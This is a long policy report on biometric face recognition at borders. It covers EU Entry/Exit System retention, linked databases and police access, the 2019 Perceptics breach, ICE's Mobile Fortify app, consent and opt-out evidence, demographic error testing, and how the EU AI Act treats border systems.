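| Situation | How long the EES keeps the data |
|---|---|
| The traveller leaves and does not return | Three years and one day after the last exit |
| Guards refuse entry | Three years and one day after the refusal |
| The EES has no record of an exit | Five years after the permitted stay ended |

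If Ama leaves Frankfurt on 10 March 2027 and never comes back, the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) erases her file on 11 March 2030. If she returns in February 2030, the file stays and a new retention period starts when she leaves again. A trader who visits every two years will therefore have a face image on file as long as she keeps travelling. If Ama became a German citizen, Germany would have to erase her file within five working days.

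The VIS, the visa database, keeps an application file for up to five years, counted from the visa's expiry if the office granted one. If Ama's visa expired on 31 March 2027, her visa photograph could stay in the VIS until the end of March 2032, two years after the EES had erased her border photograph. ETIAS, the travel authorisation for visa-exempt visitors, will hold no photographs, but under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) it will keep a refused application for five years.

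The five-year rule for missing exits is meant for overstayers, but it also applies to people whose departure the system failed to record. Three months before erasing an overstayer's data, the EES alerts member states so that they can act. Travellers who can prove an error, or an emergency that prevented departure, can have their data removed from the overstayer list and can go to court if the authorities refuse.

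### Linked databases and police access

The EU built its border, visa, asylum and police databases separately. A 2019 regulation links them in two main ways. A common identity repository brings together names, passport details, faces and fingerprints from several databases, including the EES and the VIS. A shared biometric matching service holds the templates and can compare a person's biometrics with all of these databases and with EU police alerts in the Schengen Information System.

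The Council of the EU says that this integration helps identify people involved in crime. It should also expose someone who applied for asylum under one name and for a visa under another, which separate databases would miss. But it also means that a false match can involve more kinds of record. A wrong result in a visa search, which previously tied Ama to another visa applicant, could now tie her to a stranger's asylum claim or police alert, and an officer would have to notice that the faces differ to catch the error.

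The European Union's EES regulation lets designated national authorities and Europol, the EU police agency, consult EES data to prevent, detect or investigate terrorism and other serious crime. A crime counts as serious if it is on the list used for European arrest warrants and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. Officers need reasonable grounds to think that the search will help in a specific case. A separate office normally approves the request first, but in an emergency it checks afterwards. This office must act independently, though it may belong to the same organisation as the officers who asked.

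The second route is identification. If a country passes a law allowing it, police who cannot identify someone during an identity check may search the common repository with that person's live fingerprints or face. They do not need to suspect a serious crime. The person must be present when the procedure starts, and police may search only to identify them.

According to *Who has access to EES data and for what period?*, a guide from UODO, Poland's data protection authority, airlines and other carriers can check only whether a short-stay visa still permits entry. In exceptional cases, authorities may send data to other countries or to bodies such as the UN for returns or public security.

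Before these arrangements became law, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament commissioned a legal opinion that questioned them. The group's *Data Retention under the Proposal for an EU Entry/Exit System (EES)* summarises the opinion, which applied a 2017 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected a plan to share airline passenger data with Canada. The court objected to keeping data on every passenger after departure, when nothing suggested that most of them posed a risk. According to Greens/EFA's *Study confirms doubts about lawfulness of the entry/exit system*, the EES proposal gave no evident justification for its retention periods and did not provide for truly independent review of urgent police requests.

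The group opposed the plan, and lawmakers later cut the standard retention period from five years to three. The objection still has force, because the EES keeps every visitor's face data after departure, including that of people not suspected of anything. The EU can reply that the EES is for border control, where a returning traveller's record is clearly useful. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the EES retention periods themselves.

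### Why a leaked template differs from a leaked password

Travellers cannot change their faces after a data leak as they would change a password, and they use the same face at border gates in many countries.

Websites can protect passwords by storing only a hash of each one and checking whether the hash of what the user types is identical. Face recognition can't rely on ordinary hashing because two photographs of one person almost never produce identical templates. The system has to compute how similar the templates are, and hashing would destroy that similarity. An agency can encrypt its templates, as CBP does, but the matching software normally has to decrypt them to compare them.

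DHS argues that nobody can turn its templates back into pictures, and that a template from one supplier's algorithm is useless with another's. This incompatibility does limit what a thief could do with stolen templates. But the claim that templates can't be turned back into pictures is too strong in general, because researchers have trained neural networks that rebuild a face from a template well enough to fool face recognition software. A thief with the right software could also identify people without rebuilding their faces, by computing templates from photographs on social media and looking for the closest match among the stolen ones.

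If templates leak, an agency can change its algorithm so that the stolen ones no longer work at its own gates. But it needs the original photographs to compute new templates, so it has a reason to keep the photographs. A leak of photographs is worse than a leak of templates, because any face recognition software can process them.

### The 2019 breach

Hackers obtained photographs, not templates, in the best-documented leak of US border images. CBP was testing cameras that photographed people in moving cars at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas. Its contractor, Unisys, had hired Perceptics to install the cameras.

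DHS OIG found that Perceptics obtained approval to maintain the equipment at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019. Its staff used the visits to copy pictures onto an unencrypted USB drive, took the drive to the company's office in Tennessee and loaded the pictures onto a company server. According to the Unisys investigation, they wanted to improve performance. CBP did not know about the copying and had not approved it.

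By 13 May 2019, ransomware had hit Perceptics' network. The attacker demanded 20 bitcoin and, when Perceptics did not pay, put more than 9,000 files on the dark web. The server had held about 184,000 face images, or roughly 100,000 without duplicates, and investigators found 19 of them online. It also held 105,000 licence plate images from earlier work, some of which Perceptics had kept longer than the permitted year. CNN (2020) reported that at least 50,000 plate numbers had appeared on the dark web.

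The contract required Unisys to report incidents within an hour, but CBP learned of the theft from a news article about a week after Perceptics told Unisys.

The harm to individuals was probably limited, since the stolen faces came without names and CBP's privacy staff rated the risk as low. The failure of the safeguards is more worrying. Perceptics staff had completed the privacy training, at least one had signed rules that prohibited the copying, and CBP had prepared 56 privacy documents for its wider face recognition programme. None of this prevented the copying through an open USB port.

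CBP disagreed that it had failed to protect the data. Its chief accountability officer blamed the subcontractor, Perceptics, for ignoring its contract and normal business ethics, according to Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020). Perceptics did break the rules, but the inspector general was right to hold CBP responsible too, because CBP could have blocked the port and encrypted the data.

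Afterwards CBP did both. It also removed the equipment, made Unisys end its contract with Perceptics, and asked contractors to sign statements that they complied with security terms. Its staff inspected four airports and a test facility. They examined three of these sites more closely and found no traveller biometrics on the devices there, though they did find potential weaknesses at the airports. CBP suspended Perceptics from government work in June 2019 and lifted the suspension that September.

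CBP said it had finished the fixes by January 2020, but the inspector general kept the main recommendation open until it had seen proof. A second audit, by DHS OIG (2021), found that CBP had also failed to follow its own rules for its passport control apps. Between 2016 and 2019, it did not run the required vulnerability scans on 134 of 148 app updates.

### Using travellers' photographs to test software

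Perceptics copied the pictures without permission, but DHS's public notices allow the department itself to test new technology on travellers' biometrics. One critic of the 2025 rule objected that travellers cannot choose whether their data is used to develop algorithms.

Reusing face data has produced much of the evidence on unequal errors. NIST's 2019 study, for example, relied on photographs the government had collected for other purposes. Such tests most benefit the travellers for whom the software is least accurate.

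Testing is therefore easier to justify than most reuses, provided that the pictures stay under the government's control and the results become public, neither of which happened in the Perceptics case.

### Border photographs on immigration officers' phones

The most disputed reuse is in Mobile Fortify, an app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people inside the country. 404 Media, a US technology news site, revealed the app from leaked emails in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. It later obtained a DHS privacy document, dated February 2025, that explains the steps. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, an officer photographs someone and the app sends the picture to TVS, the service CBP uses at airports. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the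 person's fingers, and the app searches IDENT.

404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports, based on user manuals, that a match in the app can return a person's name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance* says the app draws on State Department visa and passport photographs and an FBI crime database.

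CBP deletes a US citizen's airport photograph within 12 hours. If an ICE officer photographs the same citizen in the street, however, the government keeps the picture for 15 years, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, quotes a DHS document under which CBP will keep even "non-match photographs", including those of citizens, in the Automated Targeting System it uses to assess travellers' risk.

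In its public inventory of AI systems, as reproduced by DHS AI Explorer, DHS says the app identifies people faster and supports immigration enforcement, authorised investigations and the protection of victims. These are real advantages when someone has no papers. A correct match could also end a stop sooner for a permanent resident who has left their card at home.

The airport system's accuracy is weak evidence that face searches by officers in the street would be accurate, because those officers have no passenger list to keep the gallery small. Under the formula for independent comparisons, if the software compares each face with 200 million images, keeping the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.0003 requires a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 670 billion. Good algorithms that do not follow this formula may do better, but pictures taken in the street will often be worse than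 those from a fixed camera.

In an Oregon case, a border official testified that the app had returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why it matters how officers treat a match. The inventory entry describes the results as "possible matches". Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson, who says ICE officials told him that a match is "definitive" and that officers may disregard a birth certificate. Thompson is a leading Democratic critic of the department, and this is his account of a conversation. If it is accurate, ICE gives a search result more weight than CBP says it gives one at airports.

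Chicago and Illinois have sued DHS over the app, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that defends immigrants. No court appears to have ruled on whether the app is lawful. Its use may grow. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) describes a plan to give it to local police.

According to Kimery (2026), *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Maine court records show how ICE's data on a person can also feed CBP's border screening. If an officer recorded a false match from the street in a file that CBP consults, it could therefore affect that person's screening at the airport.

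### Does the evidence support long retention?

Agencies give three main reasons for keeping faces for years: finding overstayers, linking one person's identities, and protecting children.

DHS estimates that 853,955 visitors, or 3.67% of those who arrived by air or sea and were due to leave in the 2022 fiscal year, overstayed. To find them, an agency needs to know when each person arrived, how long they could stay and whether they left. This justifies keeping a visitor's face data until departure, and longer if no departure is recorded, but not after the visitor has left on time. Keeping the data longer also cannot make up for a missing exit check. McConvey (2026), in *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*, lists incomplete exit systems and vehicle screening among the remaining obstacles.

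A commenter on the US rule asked whether CBP could delete the biometrics and keep only the record of entry or exit. DHS refused, because federal law requires a system that compares biometrics. That explains why CBP must take a photograph and compare it at departure, but not why it needs the photograph decades later.

The argument about linked identities is stronger. The traveller in Romania whose two identities came to light in the EES had earlier refusals on file, and officials could connect them only because the old data still existed. An agency could limit longer storage to the faces of people it has refused, which would fit the EU court's reasoning on passenger data. The best reason for keeping everybody's photographs is that someone may first travel honestly and later return under a false name, and the agency cannot know in advance whose old photograph it will need.

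Agencies could help show how long face records need to be kept by publishing the age of the records that exposed each case of identity fraud. If nearly all were less than five years old, the EU's retention periods would be about right and keeping records for 75 years would be hard to defend. If many were 20 years old, the EU would be losing useful evidence.

DHS says that photographs let it connect children's records to their adult records, which helps it combat trafficking. Grother's ten-year test on young teenagers showed that this matching is feasible but unreliable. The algorithm found most of them, so an old photograph could help identify a missing child. DHS does not say how many trafficked children it has found this way.

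In its economic analysis, the department puts the net cost of the 2025 rule at about $70 million a year, but says it could not quantify the security benefits or the loss of privacy.

Long retention also makes searches less accurate. Suppose a database gains 10 million new people a year and nobody returns. It levels off at 30 million people if the agency deletes each face after three years, and at 750 million if it waits 75 years. If the software compares the searched face with each stored face separately, the larger database needs a false match rate 25 times lower for the same share of searches to produce false alarms. Lowering the rate means raising the match threshold, so the software misses more of the people the agency wants to find, most often those with the oldest photographs.

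## Consent, notice and the right to refuse

The longer a government keeps a traveller's photograph, the more it matters whether she could have refused to have it taken. Ama can avoid being photographed only by not travelling, because officers at Frankfurt and Chicago can turn her away if she refuses.

### What valid consent needs

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information to understand what they are agreeing to. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. For biometric data that identifies someone, the consent must be explicit, so standing in a queue without objecting does not count.

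Travellers can't easily give free consent at a border, because refusing means losing the trip, and perhaps a job or a visit to a sick parent. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power, such as a public authority. Letting travellers withdraw consent later doesn't work either, because overstayers would have the most reason to withdraw it.

Tourists arguably consent to facial recognition by choosing to travel, since they can learn the conditions in advance and go elsewhere. This argument has very little force for people returning to the country where they live, and it weakens for everyone as more countries impose the same check.

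### What protects travellers when the law requires a photograph

Most states therefore pass a law that requires the photograph and use that law as their legal basis instead of asking for consent. The GDPR permits this, but for biometric data the law must serve a substantial public interest, be proportionate and include safeguards.

This is more honest than a consent form that nobody can refuse. It can also protect travellers better in one respect, because the limits on use and storage bind the authority whatever the traveller says, whereas a consent form can ask travellers to agree to wider use or longer storage.

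Travellers who cannot refuse still have other rights. In *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights explains that people recorded in the EES can ask to see their data, have it corrected or deleted, and complain to a data protection authority. They also have the right to an effective remedy against wrong decisions. These rights help only people who know about them and can use them from abroad. An academic in Bulgaria told the agency that visitors might struggle to see or correct their records.

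General privacy protection is weaker in the United States. The Privacy Act defines the people it protects as citizens and permanent residents, so Ama would have to rely mainly on freedom-of-information requests and the government's own policies.

### Whom the US rule covers

Under the rule in force since 26 December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security may require any non-citizen, including permanent residents, to be photographed on entering or leaving the United States. The rule ended the photograph exemptions for age, diplomats and most Canadian visitors, but kept the same exemptions for fingerprints.

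The old regulations also limited exit checks to pilot programmes at no more than 15 airports and seaports. Officers may now photograph departing non-citizens anywhere, including at docks for pleasure boats. The new rule allows photographs to establish identity "or for other lawful purposes", which is too broad to meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific.

If a non-citizen refuses to be photographed on arrival, an officer may find them inadmissible. If they refuse on departure, officials may find that they have violated the terms of their admission or immigration status. The word "may" allows officials to be lenient, but neither provision exempts permanent residents. A permanent resident who has lived in the United States for 30 years could therefore put their status at risk by refusing a photograph that a citizen in the same queue can decline.

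CBP considers case by case whether travellers with disabilities or religious objections can use other methods, such as fingerprints or additional documents. It still requires a view of the full face and may ask someone to adjust or remove religious headwear, in as much privacy as it can provide.

The department received 320 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. One commenter wanted citizens photographed too. CBP had considered this because running two procedures complicates its work and affects waiting times, but it decided to keep the check voluntary for citizens "at this time". Legally, the two groups differ because Congress ordered a biometric system for non-citizens, and citizens have a right to enter their own country.

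### When citizens decline

A US citizen who does not want to be photographed must tell airline staff or a CBP officer, who then checks the passport by hand. The department says that CBP and the airlines try to prevent any delay or other penalty. It also acknowledges that some citizens have alleged that they were sent to secondary inspection or told they could not board because they declined, but it does not say how many.

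CBP also concedes that some places may have lacked adequate signs and notices. These matter because the system photographs everyone who does not object, and citizens cannot refuse if they do not know they have the choice. The department says it trains officers on the right to decline and sends field offices reminders. It also warns that the manual check may be slower than the automated one.

Better data are available for airport security, where TSA compares passengers' faces with their identity documents. TSA's policy is that travellers can decline without losing their place in the queue and that the alternative will take no longer. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harm from AI, asked travellers to report what happened. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyses 420 reports from 91 airports, covering trips between March 2024 and early June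 2025. It excludes border checks and boarding gates.

About 56% of respondents saw no sign about the right to decline, and 74% said they received no clear information. Only four said an officer asked for their consent. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 could not tell.

The other answers show why silence is poor evidence of agreement. Of the 174 people who did not ask to opt out:

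| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 83 |
| The camera scanned them before they could ask | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Simply did not ask | 8 |

Another 23 respondents said officers gave them false information, for example that the scan was compulsory. Staff set 27 people aside for extra screening after they opted out, and in one case the delay contributed to a missed flight.

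These percentages are not representative of ordinary passengers. The group recruited respondents through its own website, social media and newsletters, and it wants TSA to stop using the technology, so people with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond. It also told people about their right to refuse, so respondents probably knew more about opting out than most travellers do, and ignorance of the choice could be even more common among all travellers. The 29 failed requests went against TSA's policy, even if such cases are rare.

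TSA's complaint figures don't reliably show how often its agents misinform passengers about opting out. TSA found 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, when it was receiving about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day, but its complaint system had no category for face recognition. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* describes a federal oversight report in which a TSA agent told US Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause delays. Interviewing randomly chosen passengers just after the checkpoint would show how common such mistakes are.

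### What EES travellers learn

The EU is clearer than the United States about what happens to travellers who refuse biometric checks. *Information for Passengers*, a notice from Hungary's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that a traveller who refuses to give a face image and fingerprints will not enter the Schengen area. The Connexion's *What reasons might lead to entry refusal from EES system?* also lists this as a reason for refusing entry, along with false passports and security alerts.

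Under the EES regulation, states must explain this consequence in writing, in plain language and in a language the traveller can reasonably be expected to understand. They must also explain how long they keep the data, who else may receive it and how to complain.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights visited nine border crossings in six countries between May and September 2024. Only two, Medyka in Poland and Narva in Estonia, had information boards or leaflets where travellers first met a guard. The EES did not start until October 2025, so this finding describes practice before the launch, not current practice.

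The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also surveyed 177 guards at those crossings. Those who answered the question on obstacles to informing travellers most often named time pressure (73%), too little information material (61%) and language difficulties (59%). Informing travellers also makes it easier to photograph them well, and 84% of guards considered advance information essential for good biometric data.

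Some official information is also too optimistic. *Entry/Exit System (EES) Border Check Process* promises travellers a smoother and more efficient crossing, although IATA estimates that the check has become slower. Later trips may be quicker than the first, but the promise is misleading for someone about to register.

States can choose to skip the photograph at the border, but travellers cannot. According to Biometric Update's *EU defends biometric EES rules as border delays and exemptions fuel confusion*, border posts could suspend biometric collection for up to six hours when queues grew too long, while the European Commission ruled out blanket exemptions for particular nationalities. The suspensions show that a border can work for some hours without biometrics, but not that it could let everyone opt out, because people with something to hide would be the most likely to do so.

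### Digi Yatra, a voluntary scheme

India's Digi Yatra is a better test of consent than any border check, because no law requires passengers to use it. The civil aviation ministry launched the scheme to move passengers through airport checkpoints by face recognition. Passengers register with Aadhaar, India's biometric national identity system, and scan their boarding pass. Automatic gates then check their faces. BOOM's *Voluntary or mandatory DigiYatra trend puzzles airport passengers* quotes an official statement that the system deletes the data shared with the departure airport within 24 hours of the flight.

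The Digi Yatra Foundation, a private company, runs the scheme. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, the central government owns 26% of the company, India's right-to-information law does not cover it, and it does not publish its security audits. Passengers therefore have little way to check that their data is deleted.

The scheme grew quickly. ICAO's *DigiYatra Overview* lists 16 state-run airports, 12 of which joined on a single day in June 2024, and reports about 6 million users at state-run airports. The number of users doesn't show how people came to join.

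LocalCircles, an Indian polling platform, surveyed people about enrolment in facial recognition at Delhi airport. TravelBiz Monitor reports that 29% of respondents had signed up without knowing it and 15% because there was no regular queue, while only 15% had joined knowing the benefits.

TravelBiz Monitor reports 10,892 responses, while The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* mentions 21,000 passengers. The smaller number may include only people who answered this question. People choose whether to answer such polls, so annoyed passengers may be overrepresented.

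In Biometric Update's *Air travellers allegedly having biometrics enrolled in Digi Yatra without consent*, Delhi passenger Tavish Pattanayak describes security staff checking documents in the queue and then asking people to look at a screen for a photograph. According to The India Forum, the aviation minister and the head of the Digi Yatra Foundation acknowledged the lack of consent and promised to train staff.

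Scroll's *Passengers can only be registered on Digi Yatra upon their consent* reports that the minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, also told airports to register passengers only with their consent. This does not seem to have ended the problem. In July 2024, SFLC.in (2024), an Indian legal group, wrote to the ministry about reports that passengers were still joining unknowingly or under pressure. It also complained that airports had too few gates for passengers not using the scheme. In *Enrollment of Passengers for DigiYatra* (2024), India's Ministry of Civil Aviation acknowledged media reports of use without explicit consent and repeated that the scheme was purely voluntary.

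Tech Policy Press' *Digi Yatra and the Defect in the Idea of Consent* argues that people trust a scheme backed by the state and may hand over data without considering the risks. Better information would help. *Digi Yatra FRT Data* (2024) includes a question to the ministry about why it did not message passengers well in advance to say that the scheme was optional. Such messages would cost little and let passengers decide before they reach the queue.

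NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, wants passengers to opt in separately before Digi Yatra shares their data with third parties, according to Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*. Passengers could then use the faster gates without agreeing to that sharing.

### Does using the fast lane show consent?

Companies and airports can argue that passengers show what they want by the lane they choose. According to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's 'facial recognition experiment'*, the industry is pressing to make biometrics the preferred option for travel worldwide. Some commenters on the US rule welcomed it as more streamlined and hygienic. Many travellers would surely give up some privacy for a shorter queue, and treating them all as victims would be condescending.

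The evidence is mixed on whether face recognition saves time. The Department of Homeland Security expects face checks to be faster than manual ones, but at EU borders the added registration makes the whole process longer. Face recognition can save time when it replaces a document check, but may not when it is added to one.

Even where the face lane is faster, how many passengers choose it depends on how many staff the airport assigns to the manual lane. Tech Policy Press reports that almost all the gates at Delhi and Bengaluru airports use Digi Yatra. In a hypothetical example, 600 passengers arrive together at an airport with ten desks, where a face check takes 10 seconds and a manual check takes 20. Given a free choice, 480 passengers prefer the face check and 120 prefer the manual one.

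| Desks | Face queue clears in | Manual queue clears in |
|---|---|---|
| 7 face, 3 manual | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 9 face, 1 manual | 9 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 9 face, 1 manual, after 60 people switch | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

When an airport has three manual desks, passengers can easily use the lane they prefer. If it cuts the desks to one and half of the manual passengers give up and join the face queue, the airport can report that use of the face lane has risen from 80% to 90%, even though nobody's preference has changed.

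Once the 60 people have switched, total passenger waiting time is about 7% lower than it would be with three manual desks. An airport may reasonably want that saving, but it comes from people doing what they would rather not do, so it does not prove that they consented.

Opt-in schemes give better evidence of what people want, and they are the only kind that the European Data Protection Board accepts at airports. In TSA PreCheck Touchless ID, according to the Congressional Research Service, enrolled travellers choose to use dedicated face recognition lanes, and those flying with participating airlines can also opt in to face checks at bag drop and boarding. Opting in can still become a formality if the number of ordinary lanes falls, so an airport that cites high enrolment as evidence of consent should also publish the waiting times in both kinds of lane.

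## Testing rules and legal limits, and what they exempt

Travellers who cannot refuse a face check depend on tests to show how well the system works for each group, and on laws to limit what agencies do with it. Several of those laws exempt border agencies from their strictest rules.

### A standard without a pass mark

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 specifies how to measure and report differences in error rates between demographic groups. According to NIST, it requires testers to report two summary measures, the worst-case ratio and the Gini coefficient. This makes selective claims harder, such as a company claiming its system is fair after comparing only two races.

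The standard does not set a limit, so a supplier can follow it in full and still report a ratio of 300. It helps travellers only if the buyer writes a limit into the contract, and that limit should apply to the worst-served group's actual error rates as well as the ratio.

### Trials before purchase

NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs, so its results cannot show whether a kiosk's camera or face finder fails on dark-skinned people. Even a small trial of the whole kiosk can catch a serious fault of this kind. In the Maryland experiment, System B failed to photograph 17.74% of volunteers in the darkest-skinned band. If a buyer had tried it on 30 such people, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been 1 − 0.8226^30, or 99.7%.

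Ruling out smaller faults takes more volunteers. If none of 300 people from a group fails, the buyer can be 95% confident that the group's failure rate is below 1%. Testing 12 groups this way takes 3,600 people.

False matches are much rarer, but a tester can look for them by comparing every volunteer with every other. A group of 450 people gives about 101,000 pairs. If none of them matched and the pairs were independent, the buyer could be 95% confident that the group's false match rate (FMR) was below about 1 in 33,000. The real confidence is lower because the pairs overlap, with each person appearing in 449 of them. Even so, a few hundred volunteers would easily be enough to detect an FMR such as 1 in 72.

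### Tests on the live system

A trial cannot catch faults that appear later, when an airport changes its lighting or a supplier updates the software, but an agency can look for these in its own records. Passports record each traveller's nationality, sex and date of birth, and the officer who handles a failed match usually finds out whether the traveller is genuine. From this, the agency can calculate a false non-match rate (FNMR) for each group. To measure false matches, it can compare stored photographs of different travellers, using the live software and threshold.

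Nationality is a poor guide to skin tone, so these tests would miss some camera faults. EU law made such faults harder to study because it explicitly allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data for bias testing. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the 2026 changes, calls this a practical deadlock. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary and follow strict safeguards. Border forces now have a firmer legal basis for measuring the skin tone of a sample of travellers.

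Outsiders also need to see the results. An agency could publish its rates of false rejections and failed photographs by group, because an impostor gains little from knowing that a kiosk often fails to find some people's faces. It could give the false match rates to an independent inspector. Agencies can fairly object that publishing those by group for a particular gate would help smugglers choose which passports to steal, although NIST already publishes such rates for named algorithms.

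### What a stricter threshold costs

When false positive rates differ between groups, NIST advises agencies to set the threshold for the group with the highest rate. An invented example shows the drawback. Strangers' scores follow a bell curve in each group, but the average is one standard deviation higher in group B than in group A. The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the group A strangers' average. Genuine travellers' scores average 8 in older software and 9 in newer, with a spread of 1.5.

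| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, older software | FNMR, newer software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, set for group A | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| 5, set for group B | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% | 0.38% |

The stricter threshold sends about 19,000 more genuine travellers per million to an officer with the older software, and about 3,400 more with the newer software. An agency that updates its software and raises the threshold at the same time would reject no more people than before and bring group B's false match rate down to the level group A had.

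The stricter threshold adds many more false rejections where a camera works badly for some people. If poor lighting lowers one group's genuine scores by one unit in the older software, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 increases that group's FNMR from 2.3% to 9.1%. An agency should therefore fix its cameras before it raises the threshold, or it will protect one group from false matches by rejecting more people in another.

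A passport gate could in principle use a different threshold for each group, because the passport's chip records the holder's nationality, sex and age. In the example, a threshold of 4 for group A and 5 for group B gives both groups an FMR of 1 in 32,000, but the older software would reject 0.38% of genuine travellers in group A and 2.3% in group B. Equalising the false match rates makes the false rejection rates unequal, and the state would be openly setting a harder test for some nationalities.

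### Accuracy limits in EES law

The European Commission set accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System (EES) in Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329.

| Check | Wrong matches allowed | Genuine matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, face | FMR of 0.05% | FNMR below 1% |
| One-to-one, fingerprints | FMR of 0.05% | FNMR below 0.5% |
| One-to-many, fingerprints | FPIR of 0.1% | FNIR below 1.5% |
| One-to-many, face and fingerprints | FPIR of 0.1% | FNIR below 1% |

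These limits address the risk that a country or supplier installs poor software. The limit for the face check is lenient. It allows an FMR of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is about 17 times the 1 in 33,000 that NIST uses in its tests. Even at NIST's stricter setting, the best algorithms miss far fewer than 1% of genuine pairs. The EU has some reason to be lenient, since photographs taken at a border are worse than the portraits in those tests.

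The limits apply to travellers as a whole, not to each group. For example, the 2023 Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 once in 72 comparisons at a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 1 in 33,000. A system with these rates would easily meet the EU's limit overall, but its rate for those women would be 28 times the limit.

The EU could check compliance by group without collecting new data. The EES regulation lets authorised staff use travellers' nationality, sex and year of birth for statistics. It also requires the Commission to evaluate the system's effect on fundamental rights three years after the start, in late 2028. Error rates by group would fit in that evaluation.

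### Which border uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses and imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III. The list has one entry for biometrics and another for migration, asylum and border control.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Comparing Ama's face with her passport photograph | Not high-risk |
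| Checking whether a passport is genuine | Not high-risk |
| Searching a gallery to find out who a traveller is | High-risk |
| Assessing whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk | High-risk |
| Helping officials decide visa, asylum or residence applications | High-risk |
| Lie detectors and similar tools | High-risk |

Two exclusions keep the check at Frankfurt off the list. The biometrics entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The migration entry covers "detecting, recognising or identifying" people but excludes the verification of travel documents. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories alongside the 2026 changes, so the scope of these exclusions may still shift.

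One-to-one checks can reasonably be regulated more lightly because they make far fewer false matches than searches, and an officer can settle a failure by looking at the passport. But the exclusion covers the face check that most travellers go through, and it does not account for failures to capture a photograph. A kiosk like System B would need no assessment under the high-risk rules.

The Act's definition of AI creates another gap because it does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A visa tool that rates applications by a hand-written list of nationalities, as the UK's streaming tool apparently did, might fall outside the Act, even though such a list can do as much harm as a trained model.

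The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition in public places does not cover border checks. The ban applies only to law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of crime, and the preamble excludes border control areas from the definition of public places.

### Weaker duties for migration

A company that supplies a high-risk system must examine its data for bias and state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. A public agency must assign trained people to oversee the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties matter because agencies have often bought software without knowing its error rates by group. But the information goes to the agency, and travellers may never see it.

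The Act also relaxes three duties that would let outsiders check border systems:

- Most high-risk systems go into a public EU register. Those for migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.
- Other public agencies must put summaries of their impact assessments in the register. Border and migration agencies need not.
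- Before an agency acts on a match from remote biometric identification, two competent people must confirm it separately. EU or national law can drop this rule for migration and border control if it considers the rule disproportionate.

The last of these rules may not help travellers at a border desk even where it applies. Remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement, and someone who stands in front of a guard's camera is actively involved. A false link found during a search at the desk might therefore need only one person's review.

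Governments argue that publishing details of border systems would help people evade them. This justifies keeping thresholds and watchlists secret, but a summary of how a system affects travellers' rights rarely contains information that would help anyone evade it.

Suppliers of migration systems can also certify themselves in most cases. The European Union's 2026 regulation lists categories for outside assessors that cover remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition under Annex III, but none for visa or migration risk tools.

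### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics and migration among the fields affected.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans took effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in Annex III |
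| 2 August 2030 | Public agencies must have brought older high-risk systems into line |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in the EU's large migration and security databases, if it was in service before 2 August 2027 |

An agency that introduces a visa-sorting tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design before then. If it introduces the same tool in January 2028, it must comply immediately, so agencies have a reason to launch early.

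The 2030 deadline for databases covers the EES, the visa database and the travel authorisation system ETIAS, which has no launch date. If ETIAS's AI components enter service after 2 August 2027, they do not get the extra time, so a long enough delay would bring the Act's protections to ETIAS applicants sooner.

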